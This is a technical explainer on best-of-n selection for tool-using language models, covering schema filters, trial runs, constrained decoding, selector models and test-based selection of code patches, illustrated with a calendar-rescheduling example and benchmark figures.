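# Best-of-n selection for tool-using language models: filtering, judging and refining candidate outputs

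## What does a best-of-n pipeline do with a tool-using model's output?

Best-of-n selection can make a language model's output more reliable without retraining the model. A program samples n answers to the same request, throws out the broken ones, and has a second model pick the best of the rest. Researchers first used the method on maths problems and programming contests. They now also apply it to tool-using models, whose output makes software do things such as search a calendar, issue a refund or run a shell command. A mistake in that output can delete a file or cancel a booking, so it helps to catch it before the software acts.

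The *generator* is the model that writes the answers, each answer is a *candidate*, and the *pool size*, n, is the number of candidates. The *selector* is the model that chooses among them. It may be a *judge*, a general language model prompted to choose, or a *reward model*, a model trained to give each candidate a numerical score.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. To connect it to a tool, a developer writes a *schema*, a machine-readable description with the tool's name, its parameters, their types, and a list of the ones that every call must include. The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The schema for a tool that moves calendar events could look like this:

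```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change the start time of an existing event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Identifier from find_events"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "New start, e.g. 2026-12-10T15:00"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"],
    "additionalProperties": false
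  }
}
```

The `additionalProperties` line rules out any argument that the schema does not list.

OpenAI's guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the user's request to the model together with the schemas. The model replies with a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the matching function, then sends the result back to the model with the earlier conversation. Finally, the model writes either an answer for the user or another tool call, in which case the loop repeats. A reply can contain zero, one or several calls. The schemas are part of the model's context, the text it reads before it writes, and OpenAI bills them as input.

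The model writes tool calls but never runs them itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude models receive a tool's schema and the returned result but never the code behind it. Because writing a call and running it are separate steps, an application can collect eight calls, compare them, and run one. This usually isn't possible for tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, because those calls have already run by the time the response reaches the developer.

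### Why one prompt gives different candidates

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. $T$ is the *temperature*. As it approaches zero, the highest-scoring token has nearly all the probability, and eight samples are nearly identical. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token early on can lead to a quite different call.

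Suppose a model is about to write a date and gives the wrong day a score of 2, the right day a score of 1, and everything else negligible scores. At $T = 0$ every candidate has the wrong day, so no selector can help. At $T = 0.25$ the right day has a probability of about 2 percent, and the chance that at least one of eight independent candidates has it is about 14 percent. At $T = 1$ the probability is 27 percent and the chance rises to about 92 percent. However, when the right day has the higher score, $T = 1$ produces more wrong dates than lower temperatures do, and the later stages have to remove them.

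Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, a study from Apple, sampled candidates at temperatures spread between 0.3 and 1.0. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, sampled all of theirs at 1.0 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95 percent.

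### The pipeline in order

```
best_of_n(context, schemas, n):
    pool = n samples from generator(context, schemas), temperature > 0
    pool = candidates in pool that pass structural_filter(schemas)
    pool = candidates in pool that pass execution_filter()   # where a safe trial exists
    if pool is empty:
        return fallback(context, error_messages)
    best = selector(context, pool)
    revised = refine(context, best)
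    if revised passes both filters:
        best = revised
    return best            # release: the software now runs it for real
```

The *structural filter* is a fixed rule that rejects a candidate for its form, without running it or calling a model. The *execution filter* runs a candidate, or runs tests on it, and rejects it if it fails. The remaining candidates go to the selector. *Refinement* then has a model revise the winner using errors, criticism or the other candidates. A revision can contain new mistakes, so the pseudocode sends it through the filters again. The steps that need the least computing come first. Checking a call against a schema takes almost none, a trial run takes more, and a selector has to read every candidate that reaches it.

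Actual systems often use only part of this pipeline. Bhandari and colleagues passed samples straight to the selector, without either filter. Their selectors still did some of the filtering, since they picked malformed or empty calls less often than a random choice would have. This works, but it uses a large model to catch errors that a few lines of code can find.

The developer has to decide in advance what happens when no candidate passes. The application can sample again, up to a set number of rounds, with the error messages added to the context to give the generator new information. It can also ask the user a question, or stop and report that it failed, which is safer when a wrong action would be hard to undo. Releasing the least bad of the rejected candidates makes little sense, since a call that breaks the schema will probably fail in real use too. If every candidate fails on the same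 rule, the rule may be wrong.

### Calls, turns and runs

The same pipeline can select per call, per turn or per run. In selection per call, each candidate is a single tool call, which suits a request that one call can settle. A *turn* is one action by the generator followed by the environment's reply. In selection per turn, each candidate is everything the generator writes before that reply, which can be one call, several calls or a message to the user. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is a complete attempt at a task. In selection per run, the generator completes n runs and the selector compares them.

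If the pipeline selects at every turn, a 40-turn task with a pool size of four requires 160 sampled actions and 40 decisions. If it selects once at the end, the task requires four full runs and one decision. In the per-turn loop that Bhandari and colleagues used, the generator samples n actions, the selector picks one, the environment executes only that one, and the software appends the action and its result to the context. This repeats until the model submits a solution or runs out of time or context.

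Choosing per turn can change the course of the work while it is under way. Choosing per run happens too late for that, but the selector can use the outcome of each attempt. It can be impractical, though, because each of the n parallel runs needs its own copy of the environment. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on somebody's own computer has no such copies, because the user's machine is the environment.

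### An example: moving a meeting

A user asks an assistant to move Tuesday's 3 pm meeting with Dana to Thursday at the same time. The assistant's tools are `find_events`, `update_event`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. On its first turn, it called `find_events`, which returned one match, `evt_4127`, "Budget review", on Tuesday 8 December 2026 at 15:00, with Dana and two other colleagues on the guest list. The pipeline now samples eight candidates for the next turn.

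| Candidate | What the generator wrote | Stage that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON | An `update_event` call without its closing brace | Structural filter: the text does not parse |
| Missing argument | `update_event` with the event identifier but no `start` | Structural filter: the schema requires `start` |
| Invented tool | `reschedule_event`, with sensible arguments | Structural filter: no schema has that name |
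| Unknown event | `update_event` for `evt_4172`, with two digits swapped | Execution filter: the calendar finds no such event |
| Wrong date | `update_event` for `evt_4127`, to Friday 11 December at 15:00 | Selector: the call is valid and runs, but the user said Thursday |
| Delete, then create | `delete_event` for `evt_4127`, then `create_event` for Thursday at 15:00 with no guests | Selector: both calls run, and the guest list is gone |
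| Needless question | A message asking the user which meeting to move | Selector: only one event matched |
| Correct update | `update_event` for `evt_4127`, to Thursday 10 December at 15:00 | None: this is the one to release |

The pool has to consist of turns here, because deleting and recreating the event takes two calls and the question takes none.

Deleting and recreating the event is the most harmful of the eight. Neither call produces an error, and the calendar shows a budget review on Thursday at three, as the user wanted. But Dana and the others are missing from it, which is noticeable only when the new event is compared with the old one. Ta and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent deletes an alarm instead of updating it. The agent can repair this afterwards only if the old state is still in its context, which they give as a reason to review calls before they run.

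Asking the user a question is wrong here only because of what `find_events` returned. If it had returned two meetings with Dana on Tuesday afternoon, asking would be right and the "correct" update would be a guess. A fixed rule about the form of the output can't distinguish these cases, so the selector needs the conversation as well as the candidates.

A real pool would rarely contain exactly one of each error. In *ToolRM*, an IBM study, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 wrong tool calls from 25 models of very different sizes and sorted them by type. In 650, the only fault was a wrong value, like the Friday date. Another 403 had the wrong function name, which a structural filter catches only if the name is not in the tool list. Missing required arguments accounted for 45 and broken output format for 15. If that mix is typical, the later stages have to do most of the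 difficult work.

### Early history

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave the method much of its present form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model on those labels and called it the *verifier*, a word that many papers still use for any selector. At test time, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the program returned the one with the highest verifier score. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The labels were crude, since a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct.

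Cobbe and colleagues also needed varied solutions. They sampled at temperature 0 when the model had a single guess and at 0.7 when it had 100, and they stopped training the generator after two passes through the data because its solutions grew too alike after that. The generator had a simple tool, a calculator that filled in results when the model wrote an arithmetic annotation. They cite slightly earlier work, from 2020, by Nichols and others, who used sampling and ranking for collaborative storytelling.

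A few months later, in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) relied on running the candidates rather than on a trained verifier like the one Cobbe's group had used. Their system wrote up to a million programs for one contest problem, half in Python and half in C++, with randomly chosen topic tags in the prompt to increase variety. It ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99 percent of the programs. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

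When programs did pass, there could be thousands of them, but Li and colleagues limited the system to ten submissions per problem to imitate contest penalties for wrong submissions. The system therefore used another model to generate more test inputs and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the assumption that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. It solved 34.2 percent of the validation problems with a million samples per problem, compared with 21.0 percent with a thousand.

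Both systems needed a model or a set of tests made for the task. The 2026 studies by Ta's and Bhandari's groups use general-purpose models as selectors, without training them for that role.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on selection for tool-using models comes from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* measures whether a model writes the right call for a request, or makes no call when no tool fits. It can score a call by comparing its parsed structure with an accepted answer. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40 percent of the overall score in version 4, and multi-turn tasks make up 30 percent.

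*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests a model as a customer-service agent that must follow a written policy while talking with a simulated user. It has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks, and in the telecom tasks the user also has tools. Scores depend largely on the final state of the databases. The current release includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, so older scores in those two domains are not strictly comparable with new ones.

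Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task has an instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the tasks for version 2.1 in May. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4 percent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

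SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real issue reports in open-source Python projects, and a model must write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for two reasons. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited, and it found signs that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. A score is therefore a less reliable measure of a model's ability than a comparison of the same model with and without selection is of the selector.

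## Which bad tool calls does a structural filter catch, and which does it miss?

A structural filter catches malformed tool calls but misses well-formed calls with the wrong content, which are more common.

### The checks, from cheapest to dearest

The filter runs its cheapest check first and drops a candidate at the first failure.

**Does the output parse?** The software first has to find the call in the generator's text, and models write calls in different formats. The software company Red Hat gives three examples in an article on tool calling: JSON between XML-style tags, bare JSON, and a marker followed by a call such as `get_weather(city="Boston")`. A parser built for one format can miss a call in another without raising an error. In the meeting example, the `update_event` call without its closing brace fails this check.

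**Does the tool exist?** The filter looks the name up in the tool list, which removes `reschedule_event`.

**Are the required arguments present?** This removes the `update_event` call with no `start`.

A structural filter checks whether each argument has the right type and an allowed value. If the schema requires `start` to be a string, the filter rejects the number 1500 but accepts "Thursday afternoon", because the schema allows any string. The developer can tighten the schema with a list of permitted values or a pattern that the string must match.

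**Are there unknown arguments?** A call that adds a `timezone` fails, because the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false.

**Do the rules that link arguments hold?** JSON Schema can require one argument whenever another is present, but it cannot express that an event must end after it starts. Rules like that need separate code for each tool, so this check takes the most work to write and maintain. A useful rule for the calendar would reject any event identifier that no earlier tool result contained. It would catch `evt_4172`, the identifier with two swapped digits, without a trial run.

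The schema checks remove three of the eight candidates in the example, and the identifier rule removes a fourth. The candidates with the Friday date, the delete-and-recreate pair and the needless question all pass the filter.

### How many errors are errors of form?

Agarwal and colleagues published their 1,500 wrong calls as FC-RewardBench, a test set for selectors. Its error classes give a rough measure of how much structural checks can catch.

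| Error class in FC-RewardBench | Wrong calls | Does a schema check reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 | Only if the schema rules the value out |
| Wrong function name | 403 | Only if no tool has that name |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 | No, each call can be valid by itself |
| Missing optional parameter | 78 | No |
| Missing required parameter | 45 | Yes |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 | Yes |
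| Unexpected parameter | 21 | Yes, if the schema forbids extra arguments |
| Wrong output format | 15 | Yes |

The last four classes add up to 124 calls, or 8.3 percent. A structural filter would catch somewhat more than that, because some of the 403 wrong names must be invented and some of the 650 wrong values may violate the schema. If every wrong name were invented, the total would be 527 calls, or 35 percent.

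A schema check is a poor substitute for a selector. FC-RewardBench pairs each wrong call with the correct one, and the selector has to pick between them. A schema check that picks at random when both calls pass would be right about 54 percent of the time, or 68 percent if all the wrong names were invented. The six general language models that Agarwal and colleagues tried as judges each scored above 80 percent.

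The mix of errors doesn't describe today's best models. The 25 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and one of the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 687 of the 1,500 calls in two set-ups. Structural errors probably make up a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the errors of one small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, on the single-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard. With one low-temperature answer per task, it made 742 errors. About 16 percent of these were malformed syntax (86) or wrong types (31). In another 185 cases, the model failed to detect that none of the available tools suited the request. A call in that situation can still be well formed, in which case a schema check won't reject it.

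### What filtering does to the pool

Let $v$ be the share of candidates that pass the filter and $p$ the share that are correct, and suppose that every correct candidate passes. The correct share among the survivors is then

$$\frac{p}{v}$$

In the meeting example, one candidate in eight is correct and five in eight pass the schema checks, so filtering raises the correct share to one in five.

Filtering helps more when the generator produces more malformed calls. If 40 percent of candidates are correct and the selector picks at random from the candidates that pass the filter, filtering raises its accuracy from 40 to 50 percent when $v$ is 0.80, but only to 40.8 percent when $v$ is 0.98. A selector that already avoids malformed calls, as those of Bhandari and colleagues often did, gains less.

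A filter can also empty the pool. If candidates fail independently, the chance that all $n$ fail is

$$(1-v)^n$$

With eight candidates and a $v$ of 0.80, the chance that all of them fail is about three in a million if failures are independent. They probably aren't, because the candidates share a prompt. An average $v$ of 0.98 could mean that each call has a 2 percent chance of failing, or that the generator fails every time on 2 percent of requests, perhaps because of one confusing schema. In the second case, all eight candidates fail on those requests, and a larger pool doesn't help.

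Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. At a $v$ of 0.98, a run of 40 calls has a 45 percent chance of containing no malformed call. With two independent candidates per call, the chance that every call has at least one valid candidate for the filter to keep is about 98 percent. Many agents recover from a malformed call by reading the error message and trying again, so a run with malformed calls can still succeed, but each recovery takes an extra turn.

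### How often models write malformed calls

The answer depends as much on the software that serves the model as on the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so other companies can host them. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent the same 4,000 requests to each host and measured how many of the resulting tool calls satisfied their schemas. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

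| Host or serving software | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |

By the formula above, a structural filter would have multiplied the correct share by about 1.39 for K2-0905 on Together, but would not have changed it on Moonshot's own service. DeepInfra had no failures with one model and a 13 percent failure rate with the other, so a host's failure rate with one model is a poor guide to its rate with another.

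*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post by a contributor to vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, traces the causes of such failures. In its first test, K2-0905 made only 248 tool calls on vLLM, 218 of them valid, while Moonshot's service made almost 1,300 on the same benchmark. The main fault was that vLLM omitted the prompt marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on with plain text instead of calling a tool. A second bug inserted stray text wherever an earlier message was empty.

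After fixes to both, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 passed. Some of the 318 failed calls were to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. A name check catches these, but it could not have made up for the broken prompts, because the model never wrote most of the missing calls. A sudden rise in rejections is worth investigating, since a bug that causes it may also be damaging the candidates that pass.

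Moonshot has since replaced the comparison with a broader set of tests, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The accompanying post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. It attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings.

NVIDIA found a similar pattern in 2026 with Dynamo, its own serving software. In *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, the same model, Kimi K2.6, failed 22 of 36 tool-calling tests on the released version of Dynamo and 2 of 36 on the newer development version. NVIDIA reports fewer failures in Dynamo's runtime, parser and interface.

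Published rates may not cover every call. *MCP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, computes schema compliance only over calls that name an existing tool, so invented tool names don't lower the rate. Multiplying such a rate by the share of all calls that name an existing tool gives $v$.

A low rate of malformed calls does not mean that most calls are right. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for tool use. On tools from its training data, the model chose the right tool 98.0 percent of the time and the right parameter names 80.8 percent of the time, but only 68.6 percent of its calls were entirely correct.

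A structural filter checks only the form of a call, so it can't catch mistakes a model makes after its tools have run successfully. The strongest models often fail this way. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on 1,000 tasks with 220 real tools, and the best passed 82.2 percent. Several of the high scorers failed tasks after successful tool calls because they stopped too early or combined the results wrongly.

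### Constrained decoding

The serving software can use *constrained decoding* to prevent the generator from writing malformed calls, instead of rejecting them afterwards. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and samples from the allowed tokens. It repeats this until the output is complete.

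In the meeting example, the software would block the closing brace until the call had a `start`, and would block any tool name that isn't on the list. It would still allow the Friday date, because that is a valid string. According to the vLLM post, Moonshot's own service has such a component, called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time.

Constrained decoding does not produce the same mix of candidates as sampling and rejecting. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes output $y$ when nothing constrains it. If the software samples freely and throws away the invalid outputs, each valid one appears with probability

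$$\frac{P(y)}{v}$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so the valid outputs keep their relative odds. Under constrained decoding the probability is

$$\frac{P(y)}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_T}$$

where $a_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. This denominator depends on the path. An output gains probability if the mask had to remove a lot along the way.

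The effect can be large. Suppose the calendar assistant also has a tool called `remove_guest`. The generator starts the tool name with `update_event` 40 percent of the time and with `re` 60 percent of the time. After `re` it nearly always continues to `reschedule_event`, which doesn't exist, and reaches `remove_guest` in only one case in 60. The two methods then give very different pools:

| Tool name | Free sampling | Sampling and rejecting | Constrained decoding |
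|---|---|---|---|
| `reschedule_event` (invented) | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| `update_event` | 40% | 97.6% | 40% |
| `remove_guest` | 1% | 2.4% | 60% |

The mask allows `re` because a real tool's name starts that way, but `remove_guest` is then the only name the model can complete. This turns a harmless invalid call into a valid one that removes somebody from the guest list. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues for the general finding that simple masking shifts a model towards valid outputs with worse content. An exact correction would weight each token by the chance that the output will end up valid, but the software can only estimate that chance.

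The example is deliberately extreme. When the generator already gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens, every $a_t$ is close to 1, so rejection and constrained decoding give almost the same results, but filtering also removes little. The choice matters most when the generator often gets the format wrong, because rejection then keeps the better mix of outputs while constrained decoding wastes fewer samples.

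A structural filter is still needed with constrained decoding, because the decoding software may not support every feature of a schema, and the filter has to check any rule the decoder can't enforce. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on almost 10,000 real schemas, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial systems, from OpenAI and Google, came last for coverage on all but one of the datasets, although their outputs complied very reliably with the schemas they did accept.

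Speed varied just as much. On schemas for function calls, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints. It took 6.4 milliseconds with the Guidance system, because Guidance fills in text such as parameter names directly wherever the schema leaves only one option. With Outlines it took 30.3 milliseconds, plus about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. With caching, each schema needs to be prepared only once for a pool of eight candidates. These timings date from early 2025, and the software has changed since.

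### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether restricting a model's output format makes its answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions, particularly JSON mode, could make models worse at reasoning tasks and better at classification, and that parsing errors were not the main cause of the decline. A few months later, Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4 percent, even on grade-school maths problems, where the output has very little structure.

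Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish asking for a format in the prompt from enforcing it during decoding. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured both.

| Condition | Accuracy | Outputs in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Prompt asks for the format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks and the decoder enforces | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request alone lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it by masking tokens in the decoder lowered accuracy by another 1.6, so most of the harm came from the request. Of the questions that models answered correctly in free form, they got 24.1 percent wrong with the request alone and 25.9 percent wrong with enforcement added.

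*Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) is consistent with this. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding did better than unconstrained decoding under every decoding strategy tested, though reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning freely. The paper also argues from theory that constraints shouldn't hurt when prompt and grammar match, because they exclude only invalid outputs. That argument is incomplete, because masking also changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, as in the `remove_guest` example. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that this distortion is usually small when the prompt asks for the format that the decoder enforces.

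Small models may be an exception. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models under 3 billion parameters have less capacity to spare for following the format, and that they often need to write out intermediate steps that a rigid schema doesn't allow. They can then give a wrong answer that fits the schema, which no structural filter will catch.

The remedy on either view is much the same, which is to let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final output. Ordinary constrained decoding samples the reasoning $R$ from $P(R \mid q, F)$, where $q is the question and $F$ is the format, so the format affects every step of the reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes sampling from $P(R \mid q)$ and applying the format only afterwards. *The Format Tax* reports that a two-step version, in which the model answers freely and then reformats its answer, recovers the lost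 accuracy.

This suits tool calls well because the model can reason in ordinary text first, and the software can switch on the constraint when the model writes the marker that opens a call.

### False rejections and cheap repairs

The formula $p/v$ assumes that the filter never rejects a correct call, but real filters do. In one case described in the vLLM post, Kimi K2 was supposed to label its calls in the form `functions.search:2` but sometimes wrote `search:2` instead, usually after seeing that style earlier in the conversation. The parser tried to split the label at the full stop, found none, raised an error and threw away a call that was otherwise fine.

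A schema can also reject correct calls. A developer might tighten the calendar's `start` parameter with JSON Schema's standard `date-time` format. That format requires seconds and a time zone, so a validator that enforces it would reject `2026-12-10T15:00`, the example in the parameter's description. The correct candidate would fail, as would every other candidate that followed the instructions. A custom pattern for the date and time would avoid this. Schemas also commonly reject calls for having extra arguments. If the calendar's software ignores unrecognized arguments, a call rejected for an unneeded `timezone` would have worked.

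If the filter wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the correct calls, the correct share among the survivors becomes

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{v-pf}$$

Filtering lowers the correct share of candidates once $f$, the fraction of correct calls that the filter rejects, exceeds $(1-v)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the correct share before filtering and $v$ is the share that a faultless filter would pass. If 40 percent of candidates are correct and $v$ is 0.80, the filter can reject up to a third of the correct calls before it does harm. If $v$ is 0.98, the limit is one in 30. The limit tightens as the generator's formatting improves, so a strict rule that helped with last year's model can hurt with this year's. Developers can estimate $f$ by running the filter on calls they know to be correct.

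Some rejections are avoidable because code can repair the call without guessing its contents. Red Hat recommends that serving software treat field names such as "arguments" and "parameters" as equivalent. Moonshot's service rewrites the labels of earlier calls into the standard form before the model reads them, which prevents the `search:2` error. Converting the string "5" to the number 5 is also usually safe when the schema requires a number.

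Other repairs look just as mechanical but can change what the call does. If the generator adds `"notify_guests": false` and the tool has no such parameter, deleting it makes the call valid, but the calendar may then email every guest. Adding a missing brace is fine if nothing else is missing. If a length limit cut the output off partway through the date, closing the quotation mark and the brace produces a valid call with half a date in it. Code can't supply a missing `start`, so that candidate has to go back to a model or be discarded.

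## How can candidates be tested by running them, and what if running them changes things?

Running a candidate shows how the actual tool responds to it, which a schema check can't show. Software can run most code in an isolated copy of the environment and delete the copy afterwards. It can't do that with an email or a payment, so for those actions the pipeline needs a harmless substitute for the real run, or has to choose a candidate without a trial.

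### What a trial run reveals

Five of the eight candidates in the meeting example pass the schema checks. When the software runs them on a copy of the calendar, the call for the unknown event `evt_4172` returns an error. The question to the user contains nothing to run, so it passes by default. Four candidates remain, and one of them is correct.

A trial also reveals permission errors. If only Dana could move the event, every candidate that changes `evt_4127` would fail, even if it was well formed. More sampling wouldn't help, so the assistant should tell the user that Dana has to move the meeting.

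Empty results are harder to interpret. If a candidate had searched for Dana's meeting on Wednesday in the first turn, the calendar would have returned an empty list and no error. That suggests a mistake here, but it would be the right answer if the user had asked whether Wednesday was free. An execution filter therefore shouldn't reject a candidate for an empty result. The software can pass the call and its result to the selector.

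The Friday candidate and the delete-and-create pair both run without errors. A developer could catch the pair by comparing the calendar before and after each trial, with a fixed rule that moving an event may change only its times. The Friday candidate would still pass this check, because the calendar doesn't show which day the user asked for.

### Errors that call for a retry

An error should count against a candidate only if the same call would fail again. Errors caused by a missing identifier, a refused permission or an invalid value will recur every time. A timeout, a brief outage or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests an account may send in a given period) usually passes, so the software should wait and try again. Most web services indicate the difference with a status code, such as 403 for refused permission, 404 for a missing item, 429 for too many requests and 503 for a temporarily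 unavailable service.

Best-of-n makes hitting a rate limit more likely, because eight trial calls can arrive at once. If the service accepts five and refuses three, a filter that treats refused calls as failures rejects three candidates only because their calls arrived late. Such rejections affect correct and incorrect candidates equally, so they shrink the pool but on average don't change the share that is correct. If only one of eight candidates is correct and each trial has a 10 percent chance of timing out, the pipeline loses the correct candidate 10 percent of the time. One retry lowers this to 1 percent if the timeouts are independent.

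Timeouts need more care when the call is real, because the tool may have done the work before the reply got lost. Repeating `update_event` with the same start time is harmless, but repeating `create_event` can put two meetings in the calendar. The software can check the calendar before retrying. Some services also accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key.

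### Software patches and regression tests

Execution filters are most developed in software engineering, where projects come with tests and code runs in containers, isolated environments that a program can create and delete. A candidate is usually a whole run that ends in a *patch*, a set of line-by-line changes to the code. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) lists the ways current systems evaluate patches: trained classifiers, similarity measures, judges, and tests written by people or models.

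*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two groups of tests that benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use to score a patch. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests, or *regression tests*, check that everything else still works. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

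The pipeline can run the project's existing regression tests, but the benchmark hides the fail-to-pass tests. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,550 training tasks from GitHub, with an average of about 42 regression tests and two fail-to-pass tests per task. A filter that runs only the regression tests can catch a patch that breaks something, but it can't show whether the patch fixes the bug, because a patch that changes nothing also passes them all. The filter should also run the tests on the original code first, so that it doesn't reject a patch for a test that was already failing.

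### Anthropic's method in 2025

For some scores in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the May 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the model made several parallel attempts at each problem. Anthropic discarded the patches that broke visible regression tests, and an internal scoring model chose among the rest. The procedure used no information from the hidden tests. Anthropic compared the filter to one in Agentless, a 2024 system for repairing code. Anthropic used the procedure again in September 2025 and described it in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

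| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | With filter and scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

The higher scores for the two Claude 4 models come from a summary of the announcement on the website CalcSnippets. Selection removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the failures. Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts or how much the filter and the scoring model each contributed, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from running tests. Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score also includes some testing, because the model was prompted to write its own tests before trying to solve the problem.

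*Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (Interconnects, 2025) called the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the set-up behind the higher scores. Newer models have since scored higher, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 88.6 percent in May 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.8 Release, Benchmarks And More*). Researchers working with open-weight models still combine tests with a scorer, and they often add model-written tests.

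### Tests that a model writes

A model can write tests for the requested change, which the regression tests don't cover. CodeT, a 2022 method from Microsoft researchers, has one model write both the programs and the tests, then runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. Three programs that pass the same six tests score 18 and beat five programs that pass the same two, which score 10. CodeT needs no trusted tests because it relies on agreement between programs, as AlphaCode's grouping did.

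CodeMonkeys (2025) applied generated tests to SWE-bench. According to *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the system treats producing a correct candidate and identifying it as separate problems, and solves the second with generated tests and a model that chooses among the candidates.

R2E-Gym and DeepSWE, two open-source projects for training coding agents, combine both kinds of test with a trained scorer. Han and colleagues describe the shared workflow, which goes as follows for 16 runs:

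1. A trained scorer reads all 16 runs and keeps the best eight.
2. The software runs the regression tests on the eight patches.
3. It runs a set of tests that a model has written for the issue.
4. The scores from the first stage decide among the patches that are left.

In results Sun and colleagues compiled for SWE-bench Verified, selecting from 16 runs raised R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4 to 49.4 percent and DeepSWE from 42.2 to 59.0 percent. These gains come from the whole workflow, including the scorer.

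The scorer also uses most of the tokens needed for checking. Han and colleagues measured about 1,035,000 checking tokens per task for DeepSWE. The scorer used about 827,000 of these, and writing tests used most of the rest. They replaced the first stage with a comparison that needs no extra model pass. It measures whether the generator's internal states during a run are closer to those of successful or failed training runs. The final score was 60.1 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the original workflow, and checking used 62 percent fewer tokens.

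### When the tests are wrong

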